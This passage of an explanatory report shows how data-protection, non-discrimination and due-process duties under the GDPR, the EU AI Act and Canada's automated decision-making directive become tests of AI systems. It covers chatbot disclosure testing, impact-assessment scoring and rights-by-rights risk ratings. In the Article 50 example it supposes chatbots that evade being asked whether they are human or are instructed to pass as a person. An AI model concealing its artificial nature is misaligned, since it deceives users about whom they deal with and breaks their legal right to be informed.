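# Turning rights-based legal duties into executable evaluations of AI systems

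## What does it mean to turn a legal right into a test?

Rights-based evaluation of AI turns legal duties that protect people into tests of AI systems. Each test is an executable evaluation, meaning a repeatable procedure that runs the system on defined inputs or situations and uses a stated rule to produce a result. The rule comes at least partly from the law.

The rights fall into three groups. Data protection governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. For example, a clinic that collects a patient's phone number to confirm appointments may not simply give it to an advertiser. Non-discrimination law forbids treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin (direct discrimination). It also forbids neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification (indirect discrimination). CV-sorting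 software that marks down gaps in employment may disadvantage women who took time off to raise children, although sex appears nowhere in the program. Due process entitles a person subject to a decision to notice, reasons, a chance to be heard, an impartial decision-maker and a way to challenge the result. If a benefits office stops a payment because a program flagged the claim, the claimant should be told of the decision and the reason for it, and should be able to contest it.

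A right belongs to a person, the rights-holder, and creates a duty for another party, the duty-bearer, to do something or refrain from doing it. The claimant has a right to reasons, so the benefits office has a duty to give them. One right can create duties for several parties. The office cannot explain a flag it does not understand, so the law may also require the company that built the program to supply documentation. Duties are easier to test than rights because they describe conduct, which can be observed.

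### The two European laws

Many of the duties come from two European Union laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), has applied since May 2018. It protects the "data subject", the person whom the data describe, by placing duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Under the principles in Article 5, controllers must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, collect them for specified purposes, keep them secure, and limit how long they keep them. Article 5(2), reproduced in *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they follow these principles. Article 35 requires them to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people.

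The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate products. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, who develops an AI system or model and supplies it, and the deployer, who uses it under their own authority. *AI Act*, an overview by the EU's executive body, the European Commission, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring. It puts detailed requirements on "high-risk" uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. It imposes transparency duties on chatbots and generative systems, and leaves most other systems alone. The Commission's reason for legislating bears directly on testing. It argues that often nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or a benefits claimant was unfairly disadvantaged.

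Article 27 also requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but that duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
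|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for older generative systems to mark their output |
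| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including deployers' duties and the FRIA |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. At the end of 2026, a bad result on a test of a deployer's high-risk duties under the AI Act may predict a future breach, but it cannot show a current one because those duties do not yet apply. Even after December 2027, the rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The GDPR and equality law apply to the same systems in the meantime.

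### From legal text to verdict

Getting from a statute to a finding about a system takes seven steps, and different people have authority over different ones.

| Step | What someone has to decide | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Which provision applies, in which version and from what date | The legislature writes it; the tester selects it |
| Duty | What the provision requires and what it exempts | Regulators in guidance, courts with final authority |
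| Duty-bearer | Which company, person or public body must act | The statute defines the roles; regulators and courts apply them to the facts |
| Observable conduct | Which outputs or actions count as performing the duty | The test designer, sometimes with official guidance |
| Metric | Which situations to run, how many, and how to score them | The test designer |
| Threshold | How much failure is too much | Occasionally the statute, otherwise the test designer |
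| Verdict | Whether the result, with everything else known, amounts to a breach | A supervisory authority or a court |

The weak point is in the middle steps, choosing the metric and the threshold. Legislatures and courts have authority over the opening steps and the last one, but engineers and researchers usually make these middle choices, and nobody has appointed them to interpret the law. A 95% pass mark may be a sensible engineering target, but using it in a test doesn't make it a legal standard.

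Test designers use a small set of tools. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, such as five hundred questions about the GDPR with an answer key. A simulation stages a situation, perhaps over many turns, with a script or another model playing the customer or the official. Because simulations produce more text than people can read, designers often use a model judge, a language model that grades the output or conduct of the system under test. An audit examines a system against stated criteria. The system's owner or an outsider may carry it out, and it may combine tests with interviews and a review of internal documents. An impact assessment is a documented inquiry, usually before use, into how a system may affect people and what will be done about it. It is not executable itself, but it can supply material for tests because it names the people at risk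 and the safeguards promised to them.

All of these tools face the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. Nobody can observe lawful treatment directly either. A test that searches chat transcripts for the words "I am an AI" would fail a chatbot that shows the same message in a large banner above the chat, because the banner is not in the transcript. It would pass a chatbot that buried the words in a long block of terms and conditions. Repeating the test would not expose the fault, because it would return the same scores every time.

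### Twelve failures in a thousand conversations

Article 50(1) of the AI Act is one of the simplest duties that protect a right. Under its current wording, reproduced in *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, providers must design and develop systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The provision does not call this a right, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) use the phrase "right to be informed". Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to an authority. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

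Suppose a company sells a customer-service chatbot under its own name. A tester runs 1,000 simulated conversations with it, and a model judge finds no disclosure in 12 of them, a failure rate of 1.2%. Has the company broken the law?

The first step is to check whether the duty applies. The European Commission lists four conditions that must all hold: the product is an AI system, it is intended for two-way interaction, the interaction is direct, and the other party is a natural person. An autoresponder that follows fixed rules fails the first condition. If a human agent properly reviews each AI draft and sends it as the customer's main contact, the interaction is not direct. The duty also has exceptions. One covers certain systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Another applies where the artificial nature of the interaction is obvious to a person who is "reasonably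 well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission confines this second exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, and expects the provider to demonstrate that it applies. A coding assistant open only to professional developers qualifies, but a public helpdesk chatbot does not, so this company must disclose.

The provider bears the Article 50(1) duty, whoever its customers are. A shop that merely installs the chatbot on its website does not take over that duty. But if the shop retrains the system and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system. The tester also has to test the system rather than the underlying model, because Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, only to systems. Sending 1,000 queries straight to the model would bypass the interface where the company may have placed its notice.

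The European Commission accepts a written label, a greeting in the chatbot's first message or a spoken statement at the start of a call as ways to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system. It says that a line in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only machines can read, the word "assistant" or a statement such as "this system uses LLMs" is not enough on its own. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as companion apps or financial advice. It also expects disclosure whenever a user asks what they are talking to or seems likely to be confused about it.

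Somebody then has to read the 12 transcripts against those rules. Suppose that in four of them the customer's screen showed a clear banner that the transcript did not record. Those four are errors of the test. In five others, the chatbot introduced itself only as "your assistant", and there was no other notice. In the last three, it disclosed properly at the start but dodged the question when the customer asked whether it was human. That leaves eight apparent failures of two kinds, and a judge that looked only at opening messages would have missed the second kind. There may be others like them among the 988 conversations that passed.

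The judge's accuracy matters a lot when failures are this rare. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of compliant conversations would flag about ten in 1,000 even if the chatbot disclosed every time.

The meaning of the 1.2% failure rate also depends on how the thousand conversations were chosen. If they were a random sample of real use and the count of 12 were sound, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the true rate between about 0.7% and 2.1%. For a service with a million conversations a month, that is roughly 7,000 to 21,000 conversations without disclosure. If the tester wrote the prompts to trick the chatbot, the failures reveal a weakness, but the 1.2% is a poor guide to ordinary use. An overall rate can also conceal failures concentrated in one group. If the 12 failures were the only 12 conversations in Maltese, the system failed in every Maltese conversation tested. The Commission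 asks providers to take account of children, older people and people with disabilities wherever the system is likely to meet them, so a test that reports only an overall rate omits legally relevant results for these groups.

Article 50(1) sets no numerical threshold. On a strict reading, the provider owes disclosure to each person, so failing to inform even one customer breaches the duty. The European Commission leans this way when it writes that everyone who interacts with the system must be "effectively and consistently informed" throughout its life. Article 50(2), on marking AI-generated content, also gives the strict reading some support, since it asks for reliable technical solutions only "as far as this is technically feasible", and Article 50(1) has no such qualification. A provider could answer that the duty concerns how it designs and develops the system, and that a well-designed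 system may still malfunction occasionally. The strict reading seems to fit the text better, but neither reading yields a threshold such as 1%. There is no official checklist either. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, the code of practice on AI-generated content covers marking and labelling, while providers work out adequate measures for Article 50(1) themselves.

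The duty is owed to natural persons, but the customers in the test were simulated. The failures are therefore evidence about the system's design, not cases of a real customer going uninformed. If the company had not yet released the chatbot, the failures would not be evidence of a breach at all, because the Act does not cover testing before a system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

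A national market surveillance authority decides whether the company has broken the law. Where the same company provides both the chatbot and its underlying model, the Commission's AI Office generally decides instead. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). In setting a fine, the authority considers how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and whether it was negligent or intentional. A company that found the fault in its own test and fixed it within a week could be treated very differently from one that had instructed its chatbot to pass as human, even if both had scored 12 in 1,000.

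### Knowledge, behaviour and compliance

Reports of test results often fail to distinguish three claims: that a model can describe the law correctly, that it behaves lawfully, and that an organisation complies. Each needs its own kind of evidence. A benchmark of legal questions can show that a model correctly describes what Article 50(1) requires. To learn whether the model discloses that it is an AI when a customer asks, a tester has to put it in that situation, usually in a simulation. Checking whether the organisation meets its obligations takes an audit or an official investigation, because much of the evidence lies outside the model, in contracts, records, interface designs and staff decisions.

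A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. A model may explain Article 50(1) correctly and still claim to be human when its operator instructs it to play "Emma from the support team". A provider can meet the basic disclosure duty in an ordinary setting by putting a clear notice above the text box, even if its chatbot has no knowledge of the AI Act. "Lawful behaviour" is shorthand when applied to a model, because the law places its duties on providers, deployers and controllers. The model's conduct is evidence of whether they have met those duties.

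The GDPR ties compliance least closely to how a system behaves. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *The accountability principle* explains that a controller must adopt the measures and policies needed to follow the data-protection principles and must also be able to prove at any time that it follows them. A hospital whose chatbot has never revealed a patient's record, in testing or in use, would still fall short if it could not produce that proof. Complying with one duty also does not guarantee compliance with the others. For example, the AI Act generally prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace, even if an employer tells its staff clearly and in good time that software is reading their emotions from their faces.

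## How does Canada turn a questionnaire into a legal consequence?

Canada's federal government has set both the metric and the threshold itself, whereas European law mostly leaves them to whoever designs the test. Before a department starts using an automated decision system, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). A published formula turns the answers into a percentage, which determines some of the safeguards the department owes to the people affected. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, gives the scoring rules. The Secretariat supports the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments.

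The duty to complete the AIA comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. The Directive is a mandatory administrative policy under the Financial Administration Act, not a statute. It binds departments and their officials but not private companies. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a privacy bill tabled in June 2026 (Bill C-36) contains some duties on automated decision-making but deliberately leaves out AI.

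About 97 federal institutions fall under the Directive, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is excluded because of its founding statute, and national security systems are also excluded. The Directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones that they have significantly modified. A system needn't use AI to be covered. The Directive covers software that scores clients or summarises their files for an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision, but not software that only applies an age limit written into a regulation.

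The government requires stronger safeguards for higher-stakes decisions because Canadian administrative law does the same. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines procedural fairness as a principle whose requirements increase or decrease with the significance of a decision and its impact on rights and interests. A person who loses a disability benefit is entitled to more procedural protection than one whose parking permit arrives a day late. The AIA is meant to place a whole system on that scale before it handles any cases. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a paper from the design stage, gives better-informed decisions, easier legal compliance and public confidence as further reasons for using impact assessments. It adds that an assessment can serve as evidence of due diligence and so limit liability.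 Because a department may one day rely on its AIA as a defence, it is important to establish what the score is evidence of.

### The scoring formula

Staff answer 65 questions about risk in six areas, worth up to 169 points in total, and 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
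| System | Capabilities, developer, accountability in the department | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Explainability, learning during use, use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The type of administrative decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, equality, privacy, health and income; duration and reversibility | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy | 16 | 55 |
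| Total | | 65 | 169 |

Of the 77 mitigation points, 10 are for consultations and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the current score is the raw score minus 15%. Otherwise, the current score equals the raw score. The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76%.

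Suppose a department builds a system that decides applications for a training grant, and the staff's answers add up to a raw score of 90. That is 53% of 169, which is Level III. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the deduction. The deduction would lower the score to 76.5, or 45%, and move the project to Level II. With fewer than 62 points, the project stays at Level III.

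Mitigation therefore affects the result only if a department scores at least 62 points. A score of 61 earns no more than a score of zero, and 77 earns no more than 62. The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is a little above a boundary, roughly from 43 to 49, 85 to 99 or 127 to 149, so a project with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III whatever its safeguards.

The weights matter as much as the switch. Data questions carry more points than impact questions, so a project that scored the maximum on all 20 impact questions and nothing elsewhere would have 52 points, or 31%, which puts it at Level II, officially "moderate impact". Projects with grave effects will usually score points in other areas too, but adding the scores together still allows low scores on data and design to offset a severe effect on someone's rights. A project with no points on the data questions cannot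 reach Level IV, because the other five areas together come to at most 114 points, or 67%. Some European methods do not allow scores to be averaged across rights.

### What each level triggers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat began its fourth review of the Directive in 2024 and put amended requirements out for consultation that November in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Its 2026 instructions for the AIA follow an amended version of the Directive, which includes a second reporting duty that the 2023 text lacked. Some section numbers have changed since the consultation, so the final wording may differ in places from the draft requirements below.

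| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as Level I | Notice must also direct clients to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation of any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
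| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person must make the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |
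| Bias testing and monitoring | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Recourse | Required | Required | Required | Required |

In the grant example, one mitigation point determines whether a person must make the final decision. With 62 points, the system may refuse applicants on its own, and an assistant deputy minister can approve the system. With 61, a person must decide each application, and the deputy head must approve the system. In both cases, the department must consult one expert and give refused applicants individual explanations.

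Some mitigation questions cover things that departments must do anyway. For example, staff earn points for describing the recourse process, although the Directive requires recourse at every level. Meeting existing obligations can therefore bring a department closer to the deduction.

Bias testing is the requirement closest to an executable evaluation. Under the draft, departments must set up processes to test the data and the model for accuracy, unintended bias and other factors that may infringe human rights. They must then monitor outcomes on a schedule, and record complaints and cases where staff override the system. Although the government has set a pass mark of 80% for the mitigation questionnaire, it has set none for these tests, and the draft names no fairness metric or acceptable error rate.

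### Answers about a project

Anyone with the completed answers and the matching version of the questionnaire can easily recalculate the result. The Government of Canada released the code for a prototype of the tool under an open licence, and in that code the name of each possible answer includes its weight. In the code's example, "Yes" adds three points and "No" adds none.

However, the score is calculated from what staff report about a project, without running the system. If a department replaced its model with one that wrongly refused twice as many eligible applicants, the score would stay the same as long as the staff's answers did. Even an answer about testing may contain no test result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes asking whether the department has assessed, or will assess, performance for clients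 of different genders, ages, races and disabilities. A department could truthfully answer yes before testing anything, or after a test that went badly.

A questionnaire makes sense as a way to allocate safeguards. Departments first complete the AIA at the start of the design phase, when there may be no system to run but they need to know whether to plan for human decision-makers or an outside review. They complete it again just before launch to check that the answers match what they built. However, it is a mistake to read a low level as a finding that the system treats people lawfully.

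The instruction for unknown answers makes that reading riskier. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells staff who do not know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it treats an unknown danger as absent. If staff in the grant example could not answer two risk questions worth three points each, the raw score would fall from 90 to 84, just under 50%. The project would then drop to Level II without any deduction, and the system could make decisions on its own.

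In version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an older edition of the online tool, a blank form shows a score of zero and Impact Level 1. A safer rule would be to calculate the score twice, once with the lowest option for every unknown answer and once with the highest. If both scores gave the same level, the missing answers would not affect it. If the levels differed, the department would know which questions to investigate before launch.

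Several people may catch a wrong answer. Under the amended Directive, a senior official must approve the AIA, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat can ask for documents. Peer review is the most thorough check. Under the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first validate the answers and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should not continue until the department has dealt with them. They should also have access to the model where possible and examine evidence of bias testing, but they need not reproduce the system's outputs. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide lists this as a possible conflict of interest, which the department must manage.

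The Directive requires peer review only at Level II and above. If wrong or missing answers put a project in Level I, no one has to do the review most likely to catch the mistake. The government could address this by having outsiders check a random sample of Level I assessments.

### What happened when departments used it

Departments published very few AIAs in the first years. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, counted five since April 2019. The three were on the Secretariat's policy team, though their report did not represent the government's official view. By comparison, the government's shared IT agency had documented more than 300 AI projects at various stages in the 2019–20 financial year. Many of those projects would have been outside the Directive, since it covers only administrative decisions and excludes systems from before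 April 2020. Bitar and colleagues also suggested that the pandemic had drawn staff away and that some departments may not have known about the Directive.

Some of the five assessments appeared only after the system was in use, so the people affected could not have read them beforehand. This did not breach the Directive, which set no deadline for publication. The Directive also required a "meaningful explanation" without defining one, and did not oblige departments to publish peer reviews. Sanctions for breaking it could range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but at the time of the review the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action under it.

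The government corrected several of these faults in April 2023. The *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2023) required departments to publish both the AIA and the peer review findings before launch. They also strengthened the rules on bias testing and explanation, and extended the Directive to internal services such as hiring, where it had not previously protected federal employees. Use of the AIA had spread by August 2024. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the federal police among the bodies that had completed one by then.

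The fourth review dealt with enforcement and human rights. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wanted to "increase and verify" compliance, so it proposed that each department send it a signed summary of how a system meets the Directive before launching that system. The Secretariat would publish an overview every year. It also proposed asking whether any variable in a system could stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode may stand in for ethnic origin. This question is useful for detecting indirect discrimination, and a tester could then check how well the variables predict the characteristic. Another proposal would loosen the requirements by dropping the duty to release the government's custom source code, on the grounds that no other federal code had to be released. The questionnaire has also grown from an earlier version that had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

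The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put the system at Level I. The rules at the time required the department to give the public a general explanation of common decisions. The department did not have to post a notice, consult an outside expert or analyse the effects on different groups, and the system could make decisions without direct human involvement. The amended rules, as drafted, would require a notice at Level I but still would not require an expert to check the score.

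IRCC (2023), the federal immigration department, reported a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35 for one of its systems. The mitigation score earned no deduction, and the system was rated Level II, so the department had to consult at least one expert and publish the review or a summary. The department wrote in the assessment that regular monitoring helps to identify bias or discrimination early. A reviewer could check this process by asking for the monitoring records, but describing it is not a measurement of bias. The department also wrote that it might withhold the system's rules from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Applicants might game the rules if they knew them, but withholding the rules makes it harder for applicants to show that one was irrelevant or unfair, even if they have the complete AIA.

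Applicants for Canadian visitor visas face a similar difficulty. The immigration department uses an automated system to sort overseas applications by risk, which affects how staff handle them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's AIA and an official peer review of this system with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents stressed transparency, procedural safeguards and limited impacts. The applicants could not see how the department reached its decisions, so they compared cases to try to work out the criteria. Their experience also depended on their position in the international visa system, although the department presented its procedure as uniform. Long, uncertain waits were a burden in themselves, and the paper concludes that the AIA did not adequately capture this burden.

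People who post on Reddit about visas are not a random sample of applicants, and they usually can't tell whether an algorithm, an officer or a backlog caused a delay. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often the system makes mistakes, but stronger evidence that the questionnaire leaves out something that matters to the people affected. Waiting is also fairly easy to measure, since the department could use its own records to compare processing times by nationality and risk group. It could then investigate whether the sorting caused any differences.

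The same study describes a dispute over Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used since 2018 to condense visa files for officers. Lawyers complained of generic refusals that seemed unconnected to applicants' evidence. The department replied that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. The Directive could still apply, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat includes summaries that help officers decide in its scope, whatever the technology. Chinook's age may matter more, because the Directive covers a tool from 2018 only if the department has significantly modified it since April 2020.

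Outsiders can find an AIA only if they know that the system exists. People consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat during the third review asked for a public register of automated decision systems, and in November 2025 the government released a federal AI register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the descriptions in all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, but did not test the systems. It found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, mostly to improve efficiency. The entries covered capabilities, data sources and vendors, among other things, but gave little information about the discretion staff keep, the training they need or how they handle uncertain outputs. The paper concluded that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than as decisions that people can contest. An entry would be more useful to someone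 whose application was refused if it linked to the AIA and the peer review, stated what the system contributed to the decision, and explained how to challenge it.

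## What do European impact assessments ask for, and can their answers be tested?

European law requires two kinds of impact assessment, the DPIA for personal data and the FRIA for certain high-risk AI systems. Neither has to produce a score, as Canada's does. Some of the answers are predictions about how a system will behave, which a tester could check by running it. Running the system would not settle answers about contracts, laws or values.

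Suppose a city plans to introduce an AI system in 2028 that decides who qualifies for housing benefit. The city would need both assessments.

### What the city must write down

| | DPIA (Article 35 GDPR) | FRIA (Article 27 AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any controller planning high-risk processing of personal data | Public bodies and private providers of public services, for most uses listed in Annex III; any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance |
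| When | Before processing starts, with a review if the risk changes | Before first use, with an update if the recorded details change |
| Minimum content | The processing and its purposes; necessity and proportionality; risks to people; measures against those risks | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; the groups it is likely to affect; specific risks of harm; human oversight; the response if harm occurs, including complaints |
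| Which authority is involved | The data protection authority, if the controller cannot reduce a high risk | The market surveillance authority, which normally receives every result |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |

Article 35 always requires a DPIA when systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people leads to decisions with legal effects. The housing system fits that description. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, lists further warning signs in a standard form, its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). They include combining datasets, using new technology and processing data about vulnerable people, who may be unable to refuse.

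A DPIA must cover necessity and proportionality. Processing is necessary if the city could not achieve its purpose in a less intrusive way, and proportionate if the benefit justifies the intrusion. Article 27 does not list either one separately, although both matter whenever a public body limits a right.

Only some organisations that use high-risk systems have to write a FRIA. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 27*, the duty falls mainly on public bodies and private companies that provide public services, and even they are exempt for systems used in critical infrastructure. A supermarket chain that sorts CVs with AI uses a high-risk system but does not have to write a FRIA, though it would probably still need a DPIA.

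Both assessments describe the system, the people at risk and the safeguards. Under the original Article 27(4) of the EU AI Act, a FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. The newer wording lets the deployer refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The city therefore doesn't have to describe its software twice, but it can easily repeat a mistake from the DPIA in the FRIA.

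### How assessors rate a risk to a right

Neither law prescribes a rating scale. As a result, different national methods have developed for DPIAs, including a French software tool, a German model and a Spanish guide, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *One template to rule them all*.

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, proposed an influential method for FRIAs that rates every affected right separately on four indicators. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), the assessor first rates the probability of harm and the exposure, meaning how many of the people concerned the harm could reach. A table combines these into a level of likelihood. The assessor then rates the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome or reverse it, and a second table combines those into a level of severity. A third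 table combines likelihood and severity into an overall level for that right.

In the housing example, the system might wrongly refuse people with irregular earnings, such as couriers paid per delivery. Probability is the chance of a wrong refusal, and exposure depends on how many applicants have such earnings. Gravity could be very high because a refused applicant may lose their home. Effort depends on how quickly an appeal can restore the payment and whether the applicant still has a home by then.

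The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has built this method into free software. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a six-step workflow. The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, and gives each right four ratings. After the user enters safeguards, the program recalculates the risk that remains, called the "residual risk", and exports a report. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. Canada's questionnaire has the same limit.

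*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, uses a similar method. It provides one questionnaire for researchers and another for the people who review their proposals. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the note has four levels (low, medium, high and very high) and rejects both numeric scores and averages across rights. A footnote dates the note's web research to January–May 2024, and the note does not mention the new timetable the EU adopted in 2026.

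The European Commission published its own draft FRIA template on 16 November 2026. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Its questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). The Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems and plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

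These documents differ a good deal in legal weight.

| Document | What it offers | Standing at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB's DPIA template, March 2026 | A common structure for reporting a DPIA | Version 1.0, adopted for public consultation |
| Catalan FRIA tool, October 2026 | Four indicators per right, on four levels | A regulator's aid; using it does not establish compliance |
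| Expert note, May 2026 | Four levels of likelihood and severity for each right | Advice to research applicants, expressly not official EU guidance |
| Commission's draft FRIA template, November 2026 | Questions that follow Article 27(1) | Open for comments until 15 January 2027; deployers will have to use the final version |

The Catalan tool and the expert note apply the same approach, so their agreement supports the method less than agreement between independent sources would. Mantelero wrote the note and also led the project behind the Catalan model, which the Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025) describes as pioneering in Europe.

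### From an error rate to a rating

A test can supply evidence for some of the four indicators. Suppose the city runs the system on 2,000 old applications from people who experienced staff have confirmed were entitled to the benefit. The system wrongly refuses 15% of the applicants with irregular earnings (60 of 400) and 3% of the others (48 of 1,600). These rates estimate the probability of harm for each group, and the city's records can show how many people are in each group.

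A 15% error rate is hard to translate into a rating. One assessor might call a 15% chance of wrongly losing housing benefit "medium" because most applicants get the right answer, while another might call it "very high" because no caseworker who made that many errors would keep the job. The city should therefore record the error rate next to the rating, so that a reader can disagree with the rating without repeating the test.

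Gravity and effort are harder to test because the system's output does not show what a refusal does to a family with no savings. The city could instead gather evidence from tenants' groups and from records of evictions after past refusals and of how long appeals took.

Tests are particularly useful for residual risk. Suppose the city responds to the 15% figure by having caseworkers review every refusal, and the assessor lowers the probability from "high" to "low". The assessor is predicting what the caseworkers will do, and the city can test that prediction by giving them the same 400 cases. If they correct only 12 of the 60 wrong refusals, the error rate falls from 15% to 12%, so the review has barely changed the risk.

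### Why averaging misleads

Averaging the ratings into one figure for the whole system can hide a severe harm to one right. Suppose an assessor scores the harm to each right from 0 to 100 and calls anything up to 25 "low". The housing system scores 90 for the right to social and housing assistance and 2 each for freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and the right to education. The average is 24, so the project is rated low risk even though it may make people homeless.

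An organisation could also improve its result by adding rights that its system hardly affects, because each one lowers the average. If the assessor had considered only housing assistance, the score would have been 90. Adding three other rights brought it down to 24 without making anyone safer.

Mantelero rejects a composite index across rights and criticises Canada's summed score. The deeper objection to combining scores is that a person who loses their home is not compensated by their neighbour's freedom of speech. Numbers also suggest more precision than the ratings have. The ratings only give an order, but averaging assumes that the distance between "high" and "medium" equals the distance between "medium" and "low", which nothing establishes.

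Managers need a single answer because they have to decide whether to use the system, but they can reach one without averaging the levels for different rights. The city could refuse to launch while any right remains at "high" or "very high", and publish the level for each right so that residents can see which one blocked the project.

Rating each right separately does not remove every problem of combining scores, because the tables for a single right still combine probability with exposure and gravity with effort. Whoever designs the tables decides, for example, how to classify a grave harm that would reach very few people. A poorly designed table could hide harm to a small minority, much as an average does.

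### Which answers could a test supply?

A Catalan network for data protection officers hosts the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form that combines both assessments. The form's entries fall roughly into three groups, based on the evidence that would best answer them.

| Entry in the template | Main source of an answer | What this means for the housing system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Test | Error rates for different groups of applicants |
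| Data security | Test | Whether an outsider can extract applicants' personal data |
| Access, rectification and erasure | Test | Whether a trial request gets a full answer, a correction or a deletion |
| Data minimisation | Test, then judgement | Whether decisions get worse when the tester removes a piece of information |
| Types and sources of data | Documents | The list of fields and where the city obtained each one |
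| Legal basis | Documents | The law under which the city processes the data |
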